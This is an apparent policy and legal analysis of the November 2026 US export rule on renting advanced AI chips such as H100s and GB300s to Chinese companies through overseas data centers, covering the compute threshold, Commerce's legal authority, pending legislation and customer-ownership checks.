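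A Thai company is harder to classify if Chinese investors hold a large stake in it but no Chinese company is its parent. In 2023, BIS asked for comments on how to define companies headquartered in China and on whether sellers could get the information they needed to identify them. A company with scattered Chinese shareholders could fall outside the headquarters test, buy the chips and rent them to the laboratory, as in the first case.

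#### A listed firm with military ties rents the GB300s

The Entity List probably did not prevent listed companies from renting chips abroad, since a rental is not clearly an export, reexport or in-country transfer. A firm whose entry covered all items subject to the EAR would have needed a license to receive an ordinary American laptop in Beijing, but it could have used a Chinese laptop to log in to thousands of GB300s.

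The firm's use of the chips would matter more than its place on the list. An American cloud company could not serve the firm without a license if it knew the firm was training a model for military intelligence or to design nuclear weapons. Nor could a supplier knowingly send chips to a Thai operator for that purpose. But "military ties" covers more than these two uses. A firm training a model to manage army supplies has a military customer, and the May 2025 statement did not mention military uses of that kind.

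Timing also mattered. If a supplier shipped the GB300s in January with no reason for suspicion, and the Thai operator signed the listed firm as a tenant in June, the supplier would have done nothing wrong. If the operator had no American staff working on the account, the US-person controls would not have covered the rental either. BIS would then have had to show that the new tenancy was an in-country transfer for a forbidden use. If it could not, it might still have put the operator on the Entity List, which would have made new chips hard to get but would not have stopped the operator from using the ones it already had.

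## The November 2026 rule, step by step

The Trump administration was working on a rule on chip rentals within weeks of accusing Moonshot. On August 28, 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group had taken up the project in recent weeks. The BIS review began at about the same time.

### From the August draft to November 19

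Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the draft a cut-down version of the AI Diffusion Rule and suggested that officials might show it to industry as soon as September. The comparison fits the final rule fairly well. The AI Diffusion Rule covered almost the whole world, while the November rule adds license requirements for buyers in five more countries and for data centers anywhere that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

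On November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finishing the rule, citing two people familiar with the process. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia the same day. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal may well have sped up the rule, but it can't have prompted the draft, which already existed in August.

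BIS released the 132-page text on Monday, November 16, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19. Companies had three days to read the final text before they had to comply with most of it. Because it is an interim final rule, it binds companies while BIS is still taking comments. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

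The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

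BIS did not explain why it included the statement disclaiming authorship. Three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for failing to blacklist Megaspeed. Commerce may have been giving the Treasury credit for a rule it wanted, or making sure the Treasury would get the blame if the rule went badly. The Information's sources had described Commerce as finalizing the text, so Commerce staff probably did some of the work. BIS officials are also the contacts for technical and general questions about the rule.

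### The new end-use control

The main change is a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24. It requires a company to get a license before it exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips that it knows will go into a data center providing Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power. The section identifies these customers by the headquarters test, and also covers those from Macau and the other D:5 countries. More than 20 countries are in D:5, but nearly all the known rentals involve companies from China.

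BIS wrote that the control applies to data centers "wherever located", although Johnson describes the restrictions as covering data centers in the embargoed countries themselves. Sites in Norway, Japan and Texas could all have the same kind of Chinese tenant. The Texas site differs because sending a chip there from California is not an export, and BIS described the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centers.

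The control covers advanced chips and the servers that contain them, along with related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered classes. Chips like the H100 are in class 3A090 and computers built around them are in class 4A090. Some servers have encryption functions that put them in a different class, and the control covers those too if they also meet the chip limits. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. (BIS calls all of these "Super Intelligence" items, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.)

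The control applies to chips made in Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule, the part of the EAR that covers foreign-made goods derived from American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had widened that provision to cover advanced chips going anywhere in the world. BIS kept the wider version when it repealed the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule in November. Otherwise, much of the new control would have applied only to chips that came from the United States.

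#### Who needs the license

The duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. For a new cluster, this would usually be the server maker or distributor. For chips already in a data center, BIS names the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer". The Chinese customer does not have to apply for anything.

The words "direct or indirect" and "to or for" are meant to cover arrangements that involve intermediaries. If a Thai operator rents chips to a Singaporean cloud company, which then rents them to a laboratory in Beijing, the laboratory has indirect access. If a Singaporean contractor trains a model the laboratory ordered, the contractor is using the computing power for the laboratory, even if the laboratory never logs in.

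A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of this use at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A supplier that ships 1,000 GB300s to an operator after seeing its contract with ByteDance plainly has knowledge. A supplier may also have it if the operator is new, has no other customers and is paying with a large deposit from a company it won't identify. But a supplier that asked sensible questions and got convincing false answers would probably not have violated the control. The headquarters test is stricter, because a seller can be liable under it without knowing who owns its customer.

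BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A company that skipped these checks has to explain why, which makes it harder to claim ignorance.

The new control is much broader than the May 2025 policy statement, which applied only to training, and only if the parties knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence. Under the November rule, once a customer has enough computing power, its purpose hardly matters. The rule covers training a translation model or running a finished chatbot, for example. BIS justified the breadth by saying that computing power on this scale can support models for weapons design, cyber-espionage, disinformation and "algorithmic theft".

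BIS will review applications to rent chips to a Chinese company case by case, while applications to sell the same chips to the same company face a presumption of denial. BIS called the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, yet on paper it is more willing to let Moonshot rent a GB300 than own one. One reasonable argument for the difference is that a government can ask an operator to cut off a tenant but can't easily recover a server once it has allowed the sale. How much the difference matters in practice depends on how many licenses BIS grants.

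### The threshold of 12 million

A "significant" amount of computing power means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A customer could therefore use at most 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. With 94 eight-chip servers, the customer would have 752 chips and a TPP of about 11.9 million. A 95th server would bring the total to 760 chips and about 12.03 million, which is over the threshold.

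The GB300 takes a little more care. Each of its AI chips has a TPP of 40,000 at 16 bits, so 300 chips would come to exactly 12 million and the 301st would exceed it. But BIS uses the highest TPP at any bit length, and the GB300 is unusually fast at 4 bits, where Nvidia advertises 15 petaflops (15,000 trillion operations per second) without sparsity:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

So the limit is really 200 chips:

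| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips allowed | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | The 95th server of eight chips |
| GB300, by its 16-bit speed | 40,000 | 300 | The fifth rack of 72 chips |
| GB300, by its 4-bit speed (the highest) | 60,000 | 200 | The third rack of 72 chips |

Developers have mostly trained large models at 16 or 8 bits. For that work, a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 but uses nearly four times as much of the allowance. A customer training a model under the limit would therefore do better with H100s.

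These are small numbers for this industry. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, 95 H100 servers cost about $23 million and three GB300 racks cost less than $10 million. Every reported rental listed earlier with a known chip count is above the threshold. The smallest, ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway, is roughly seven times the threshold. The Indonesian deal that Moonshot reportedly dropped was probably above it too. At the price per chip that Tencent reportedly pays Oracle, Moonshot's $150 million would have rented about 2,100 chips, and even at several times that price it would have rented more than 200.

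#### What a customer can do below it

A laboratory with 757 H100s could try to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling weights. Each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, so at 40% of peak speed the laboratory would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (757 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or more than 10 years

In one year it would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the total. The threshold therefore makes it impractical to train a model of that size from scratch at one site. Companies could still use the site to train smaller models, run experiments, or finish training a larger model whose main run took place in China.

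The rule does much less to stop a company from serving users, because serving them does not require one large cluster. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and divide its users among them. Each rental might be below the threshold, even though the company would be using 7,000 chips in total.

#### Adding up customers and sites

The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Bangkok and 400 in Johor. Each site has an aggregate TPP of about 6.3 million. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the operator needs a license.

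Almost every modern data center has a network connection to others, so a connection alone can't make sites count as linked. The test seems to be whether the sites work as one. A cloud company that automatically moves jobs to whichever site has free machines would have trouble arguing that its sites are separate. Two sites with separate customers, software and storage would probably not count as linked just because one company owns them. The case of the ten unrelated operators is harder. They haven't linked their clusters, but their customer might connect all ten with its own software, and the operators would have little way of knowing.

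It is also unclear whether BIS will count the computing power rented by several Chinese customers at one site together or separately. In explaining the control, BIS refers to access by "an entity" in one place and by "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s, each is far below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from the restricted countries separate from the rest. That advice makes most sense if BIS will treat those customers as a group, which a cautious operator would assume.

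Hourly rental is another problem, because TPP doesn't measure how long chips are used. Read literally, the threshold would cover a startup that rents 800 H100s for one afternoon but not a five-year lease of 750 chips, even though the lease provides thousands of times as much computing. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the way it adds up sites key issues for companies to comment on, and BIS could fix some of these problems in a later version.

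### Changes after delivery

Many operators sign new tenants long after their servers arrive. If the control applied only when the chips crossed a border, an operator could fill a data center with chips for European customers and rent them to Chinese customers the following year.

BIS dealt with this by applying the control to later reexports and in-country transfers, and by treating a switch to serving Chinese companies above the threshold as a change of end use, even if the server doesn't move. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original sale, so a firm that bought its servers second-hand has the same duty as one that bought them from Nvidia's distributor.

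The change doesn't have to be a new contract. A Chinese tenant with 700 H100s might ask for another 100, or a Singaporean startup with 5,000 chips might sell itself to Alibaba. The startup's ultimate parent would then be Chinese from the day the sale closed, and the operator might learn of the sale from news reports. The knowledge requirement should protect the operator until it finds out, but probably not for long afterwards.

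For tenancies that begin after November 19, this part of the rule settles whether taking on a large Chinese tenant can itself be a transfer. The question is still in dispute for earlier tenancies.

For the new control, BIS also removed a common exemption for goods with little American content. A foreign-made product is often outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up no more than 25% of its value. A company could, for example, put American-made AI chips into a large foreign-built system with its own cooling, power and storage, and argue that the chips were a minor part of it. Under the new control, if a reexporter knows about the forbidden use, BIS considers the chips inside the finished system, whatever their share of its value. This change probably affects few AI servers, because the chips are usually the most expensive part.

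### The exemption for recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online shop. BIS wrote that these "do not pose the same national security threat". ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on such systems and run them on AI chips, so the exemption could be worth a lot to two of the largest Chinese tenants.

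The exemption applies to a use, not to a chip or a company. TikTok's recommendations and ByteDance's chatbot could run on the same cluster in Malaysia at different times of day. If ByteDance rented 5,000 chips and used all but 150 of them for recommendations, the natural reading is that only the 150 would count toward the threshold. But the operator would have to trust ByteDance's account of how it divided the chips or find a way to check it.

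The boundary between the two kinds of software is also moving, because companies increasingly use large language models to decide what to recommend. A model trained for that purpose may be able to do many other things. The exemption makes more sense if BIS is worried about what the finished system does than if it is worried about what the model inside it can do.

### The deadlines

Data centers that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before publication have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. An operator whose application is still pending on that date would have to decide whether to cut off its customer. The text of the rule gives the 90 days to data centers that want to continue an existing service, although Johnson describes the period as applying to pending and ongoing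 chip sales.

BIS wrote that a data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This is a strange penalty, because BIS can normally seek fines or prosecution when a company violates a license requirement. The threat sounds more like a warning that the operator will have trouble buying its next chips. That could still be effective, since an operator that can't get new Nvidia chips will fall behind its competitors within a couple of years. But it would matter less to an operator that already has all the hardware it wants and a five-year contract for it.

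Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, to about December 19, if they meet certain conditions. A supplier whose servers were still in its warehouse has to follow the new rule, even if it has a signed order.

The public can comment until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. BIS can change an interim final rule in response to comments, but the rule stays in force in the meantime. An operator that thinks the threshold is too low will most likely still have to comply with it in February.

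### Licenses for five more countries

The rule's other main control requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them. It has no threshold and no knowledge requirement, so a single H100 for a university in Bangkok needs a license. The rule also keeps the license requirement that BIS introduced in 2023 for a larger group of countries.

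BIS chose the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Four are in Southeast Asia, where most of the known rentals and many of the suspected smuggling cases are. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain from the public record, since none of the large reported rentals or smuggling cases involves it. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and other penalties.

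Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license, but whoever ships or transfers the chips to them has to report it to the government, monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore continue to build in Malaysia with some extra paperwork, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a license.

But the exclusion doesn't free an American company from the end-use control. The two controls apply separately, which produces different results for the rentals already reported:

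| Rental | License to bring in more chips, based on the country | License to serve the customer above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance from Aolani, Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent from Nscale, Indonesia | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent from Oracle, Southeast Asia | No, in the five countries, if the shipper reports | Yes |
| ByteDance from Nscale, Norway | No | Yes |

The table assumes that the customers are not using the chips only for recommendations.

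The five-country requirement may also affect small rentals. BIS can now put conditions on remote access in its licenses for Thailand or Malaysia, as it already could for H200s going to China. For instance, it could approve a shipment to Thailand on condition that no Chinese company uses the chips at all, which would be stricter than the 12 million threshold. The rule does not require such conditions, so their use will depend on BIS's licensing policy.

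### Chip factories and the AI Diffusion Rule

Two other parts of the rule have less to do with rental. One covers factories that make or package advanced chips for other companies. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centers, and therefore need a license, unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer or its parent company is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a factory in a third country make it under a misleading description, which a company that had lost access to rented chips might otherwise find attractive.

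The other is the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, although BIS kept one of that rule's license exceptions, for advanced computing manufacturing.

### A Chinese laboratory and a Thai operator, again

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing wants to train an ordinary commercial model on GB300s rented from a Thai company with no Chinese or American parent. Renting them by the hour was very probably lawful in August 2026. Its legality now depends on how many chips the laboratory wants and whether they are already in Thailand.

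If the customer wants two racks, it will have 144 AI chips with an aggregate TPP of 8.64 million. This is below the 12 million threshold, so the end-use control does not apply unless the operator's linked sites or other Chinese customers push the total over it. If the racks were in Thailand before November 19, the operator can rent them out without a license. If they have yet to arrive, the supplier needs a license to ship them to Thailand, and BIS may ask who will use them.

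The 2009 and 2014 opinions still protect smaller rentals. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. The threshold supports this reading, since it would serve no purpose if every rental to a Chinese company already needed a license. The older controls on weapons and military intelligence continue to apply to rentals of any size.

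The headquarters test also continues to apply to purchases, and it has no threshold. The laboratory can rent 144 chips from the Thai operator, but a seller would need a license to supply even one chip to the laboratory's Thai subsidiary, and BIS would probably refuse it.

Now suppose it wants ten racks. That is 720 chips and 43.2 million TPP, more than three times the limit. If the operator has to order them, the supplier needs a license for Thailand and, if it knows about the laboratory, also needs one under the end-use control. If the chips are already in Thailand serving someone else, the operator needs a license before it lets the laboratory use them. If the laboratory was using them before November 19, the operator has until February 17 to get a license. In all three situations, BIS would consider the Chinese tenancy case by case.

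If the Thai operator had an American parent, such as Oracle, new chips could come to Thailand without the country license, but the operator would still need permission to give the laboratory ten racks.

The laboratory might try to avoid all this by starting with two racks and adding a third later. The third rack would bring the total to 216 chips and 12.96 million TPP, and the operator would then need a license. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using GB300s in Thailand but did not say how many. Under the November rule, the legality of a new rental there could depend on whether it includes more than 200 of the chips.

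## Whether Commerce has the legal power to regulate rentals

The November rule binds operators only if the Commerce Department had the power to write it. The department relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. A rental moves no chips, so it is doubtful that it counts as any of the three. BIS tried to avoid this problem by basing licenses to supply the chips on how the data center will use them. That gives it a strong legal basis for regulating chips that have yet to ship, but a much weaker one for chips already abroad.

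### What the 2018 Act covers

Under the US Code, the president controls the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, whether by Americans or foreigners. The president also controls some activities of US persons anywhere in the world, but only activities related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services. The Commerce Department exercises these powers on the president's behalf.

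Under the U.S. Code, an item is a commodity, software or technology. A GB300 is a commodity, but an hour of its computing time is hard to fit into any of these categories. The definition of an export "includes" sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner. Lawyers don't usually read "includes" as introducing a complete list, so BIS could argue that remote use is another kind of export. That would be a stretch, because both examples involve handing over an item or information about it, and BIS has advised since 2009 that selling computing time is generally not an export.

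The definition of an in-country transfer suits BIS better. It matches the one in the EAR, so it covers a change of end use or end user even if the item doesn't move. But it begins with "means" instead of "includes", so BIS can't easily add to it.

### The argument that Congress has to act first

The bluntest statements that Commerce lacks this power come from people who want a new law. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said when announcing a bill on remote access that bad actors can train models on advanced US chips and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, made the same claim when it endorsed the legislation in June.

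Export lawyers have been more careful. Their descriptions of the Remote Access Security Act fit the view that BIS needs a new law, but leave room for it to have some power over rentals already. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* explained that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports and that the bill would authorize it to regulate remote access. Baker McKenzie wrote that the bill would "expressly expand" the bureau's authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* refers to what "many perceive to be a gap" in that authority.

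The Act's list of US persons' activities supports the critics' argument. Congress listed activities connected with specific weapons and foreign agencies, and training a commercial chatbot is not among them. If BIS could regulate any service that uses a controlled chip by calling the service a transfer, Congress would have had much less need for the list.

Defenders of the rule can reply that BIS has long required licenses because of what a buyer will do with an item. In a law journal article, Cremean (2026) argues that the Act reaches overseas through such end-use and end-user controls and through the foreign direct product rule. Congress also told the president to apply the controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", so an operator can't escape them just by calling a sale a lease. But that provision applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so BIS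 still has to show that one of them took place.

The power over US persons adds little here, since it covers neither a Thai operator nor Oracle's ordinary commercial rentals to Tencent.

Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt, so the existence of a bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the bill would "clarify" the bureau's authority, although the brief also describes a gap.

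### New shipments and installed chips

BIS has the strongest case when a supplier ships new servers abroad, because that is plainly an export or a reexport. BIS can require a license for every GB300 going to Malaysia, and now does for most buyers, so it can presumably require one for only those GB300s that will serve ByteDance. The Act's policy that the government should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" leaves officials a lot of discretion, though a critic could cite it against such a requirement.

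The case is weaker when a Thai operator rents chips it already has to a new Chinese customer. No chips cross a border, so BIS has to treat the new rental as an in-country transfer. The operator could reply that the end use has not changed, because the chips ran a cloud service before and still do. It could also point out that the new user is in Beijing, while the Act requires a change "within the same foreign country". BIS would probably do better to argue that the end use changed, since the computing takes place in Thailand whoever orders it.

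BIS had already applied this reading to cloud providers' chips before November, in its May 2025 policy statement on weapons and military-intelligence uses. Crowell & Moring noted this at the time.

Existing tenants are the hardest case for BIS. ByteDance was using 2,304 B200s in Norway before the rule took effect. If nothing changes, it will be doing the same work on the same chips the day after the February deadline. The rule requires the operator to get a license to continue, but it is difficult to see what the transfer would be. BIS would have a better argument if the operator renewed the contract, added chips or moved the customer to different machines.

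This may explain why BIS threatened such operators with "future export restrictions" instead of fines. BIS can refuse them new chips under its ordinary power over exports, without having to prove that a past rental was a transfer.

Under the Act, an in-country transfer can take place only in a foreign country. At least on BIS's traditional view, an operator in Texas that rents its chips to a Chinese company therefore makes neither an export nor a transfer. Oddly, this means BIS can regulate a Chinese company's new rental of chips in Malaysia more easily than one in Texas.

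### The Remote Access Security Act

Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, introduced the House bill in April 2025. It would extend the 2018 Act, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, to remote access. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

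BIS could then require a license for the rental itself. It would no longer matter whether the tenant was the end user, when the chips had arrived, or whether they were abroad or in the United States. The definition includes access on a "negligent" basis, so a careless operator might face civil penalties, though the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases.

If the bill passed, Commerce would have to write regulations before any rentals could be banned. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval. Because the bill requires a finding of serious risk, Baker McKenzie infers that it might not affect all cloud services.

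Some supporters described the bill the House passed as narrower than it is. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill defined remote access as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text says "a foreign person" and lists no countries, so it would also let Commerce regulate a French customer if the Secretary found a serious risk.

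The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by a vote of 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the official tally in the Congressional Record. The House used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, which came to 261 votes. The Foreign Affairs Committee had earlier approved the bill 51 to 0.

In the Senate, Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced their own version, according to MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*. The bill would cover only infrastructure rentals to "foreign persons of concern." IAPS objects that this would cover a company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not the same company if it trains the model on a platform managed by the provider. The objection seems right, since the customer gets much the same computing power either way.

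The Senate version would also require Commerce to tell Congress how new regulations would affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies, and to publish a report within a year on matters such as privacy and compliance costs, according to CongressDocket.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* showed the House bill still with the Senate Banking Committee in August. On November 16, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), reported only that the bill had passed the House. Little time remains for both chambers to agree on one text, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

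After the House vote, Baker McKenzie thought the bill was not important enough politically to get ordinary floor time in the Senate but might pass by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Megaspeed scandal has since drawn far more attention to the subject, although some senators may now think the November rule has dealt with it.

Other Senate bills would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China, have Commerce track AI chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News. None of these bills would settle whether BIS can regulate chip rentals.

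### Rentals from before the rule

In the November rule, BIS also made what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. The firm advises operators to assess their enforcement risk, which suggests that BIS thinks at least some of these arrangements needed licenses at the time.

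To support that position, BIS could argue that a tenant renting a whole cluster was the chips' end user, or that many shipments to Southeast Asia lacked the license that the AI Diffusion Rule still formally required. The second argument would be awkward because BIS had publicly promised not to enforce that rule.

Operators have a good deal of evidence that their rentals were legal before the new rule, starting with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left in place. BIS's press release on the rule described "further aligning" the protections for remote access with the controls on shipments, which implies that they had not matched before. BIS also gave existing services 90 days to get a license, which would be odd if it had considered them illegal all along. However, the older controls already covered some rentals with a known weapons or military-intelligence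 purpose.

If BIS were right, the consequences would extend beyond the original sale, because the EAR generally forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. Operators, tenants and repair companies could all violate the EAR by using or servicing the same server. The May 2026 guidance gives operators some protection, but only if they otherwise comply with the EAR, and only until further notice (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

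Operators also have to decide before February 17 whether to apply for a license. An applicant would presumably have to tell BIS who its Chinese customer is and which chips the customer uses, and BIS could use that information to investigate the earlier rental. An operator that doesn't apply avoids that disclosure but risks losing access to new chips.

### What a court could decide

A company that objects to a federal regulation normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Congress exempted Commerce's export control work under the 2018 Act from that law's rulemaking and judicial review provisions, with narrow exceptions that include civil penalty proceedings. An operator would therefore struggle to overturn the 12 million TPP threshold by arguing that BIS chose it arbitrarily or took comments too late.

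The operator could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Courts usually accept the second claim only when the violation is very clear. The requirement for existing tenants looks most vulnerable, because BIS may be unable to identify any change of end use or end user. A challenge to the licensing of new shipments would probably fail.

An operator would have a better chance of a full hearing if BIS tried to punish it. The National Academies found that, under an earlier export law, it was "far easier" to get courts to review enforcement actions than purely administrative decisions. In a case about an old rental, the government would have to show that an export, reexport or transfer took place, and the operator could cite BIS's own opinions in its defense. It is less clear how much weight a court would give BIS's current reading of the Act.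 In 2024, the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, but it based that decision on a part of the Administrative Procedure Act that Congress chose not to apply here.

Such a case might never reach a court if the operator is foreign. A Thai company can violate the 2018 Act without having any presence in the United States. But BIS might need records held in Thailand to prove the violation, and it might be unable to collect a fine unless the company has American assets. BIS could more easily refuse the company new chips or put it on the Entity List. Both are administrative decisions, which are hard to challenge.

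An American operator such as Oracle is more likely to be party to a test case. BIS can reach Oracle's staff, records and money, and Oracle has a reported $7 billion lease to Tencent to defend. But Oracle also needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips, so it has good reason to seek a license before it considers a lawsuit.

Companies can also object in public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests doing so either directly or through trade associations. Comments might persuade BIS to change the threshold or withdraw what it wrote about earlier rentals. But Congress exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure, so a company would have little basis to sue if BIS ignored its comment.

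## How a data center can find out who is using its chips

To comply with the November rule, an operator has to know which of its customers have a Chinese parent and how much computing power they can use. Many operators have never had to ask for this information. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) points out that operators that only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed export controls were not a serious concern. BIS staff needed similar information for their August review.

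### Who owns the customer

An operator has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can still turn the customer away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that chip exporters typically collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compare these with a local company registry. For riskier customers, the paper proposes collecting the full ownership structure with percentages, the names of directors and large shareholders, the intended use, and the addresses of the facilities. Commercial software can then search corporate filings for links to companies on government blacklists.

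The November rule covers customers with a Chinese parent whether or not they are on a blacklist, so the operator has to follow the chain of owners to the top as well as search blacklists. For Alibaba's rental from Megaspeed, the chain ran from a Singaporean shell company through the Cayman Islands, where the register of owners is not open to the general public. Software can find only what is in its database. Avellar and Grunewald rate even the more thorough checks as only moderately effective, because a sophisticated company can get around them.

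Ownership also changes. In August 2023, a listed company in the Inspur group described Aivres, the server maker that took Megaspeed's largest orders, as its wholly owned American unit. The listed company's next annual report did not mention Aivres, and by November 2025 the Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake at 33%, according to Asia Times. A business partner that checked Aivres only in 2023 would soon have had outdated information.

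A stake of 33% is hard to classify, too. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. The headquarters test depends instead on who the ultimate parent is. Under the November rule, as Johnson quotes it, data centers are to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control". A one-third shareholder may control a company whose other shares are spread among many owners, but may have little influence if someone else owns the remaining two-thirds. The operator might have to read the shareholders' agreements to find out which is the case.

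An operator can also compare the order with the customer's business. A six-month-old company that wants hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power is probably acting for someone else. Apex was six months old when it signed with Megaspeed, though Megaspeed presumably knew who was behind Apex. Customer checks work best when the operator wants to know who its customers are. For operators that don't, Avellar and Grunewald propose independent audits, which would test whether an operator had checked its customers or had avoided learning about them, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage talk of what the chips were for.

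### Contracts, payments and resellers

The contract and invoices show how many chips the customer is renting, for how long, and who pays. A deposit from a company not named in the contract is a useful clue. But a Singaporean subsidiary can pay from its own account in Singapore, and the operator won't see where the money came from.

Operators can ask customers to certify that no restricted company owns them. Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026) warns data center developers not to take "false comfort" in boilerplate clauses and self-certifications. A false certificate might help an operator show that a customer deceived it, but not if all the other evidence pointed to a Chinese parent company. The law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it.

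Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) finds that enforcement is focusing more on that standard and on warning signs that companies ignored. Legislation pending in June 2026 would raise the maximum civil penalty to four times the value of the transaction or $1.2 million per violation, whichever is greater. For a $24 million rental, the cap would be $96 million. The legislation would also give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case.

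Resellers make the operator's records much less useful, because only the reseller's name is on the contract, the invoices and the accounts. The operator can demand a list of the reseller's customers, much as BIS requires a list of certain remote users for H200 sales to China. But some of those customers may be resellers themselves, and the operator has no contract with their customers.

### Accounts, connections and private work

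Once the customer starts work, the operator also has access logs. Amazon, for example, identifies each customer of its Bedrock AI service and keeps an audit trail, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The paper distinguishes such account records from full know-your-customer checks. A log might show that an engineer used credentials issued to a Singaporean company, but not who owns the company.

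A network address does not reliably show who a user works for. Someone logging in from Beijing might work for a German carmaker, and someone logging in from Singapore might belong to ByteDance's AI team there, whose use of the chips would count toward the threshold. Many companies also route their employees' traffic through an office or security service in another country. An unexpected address is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it does not identify the parent company.

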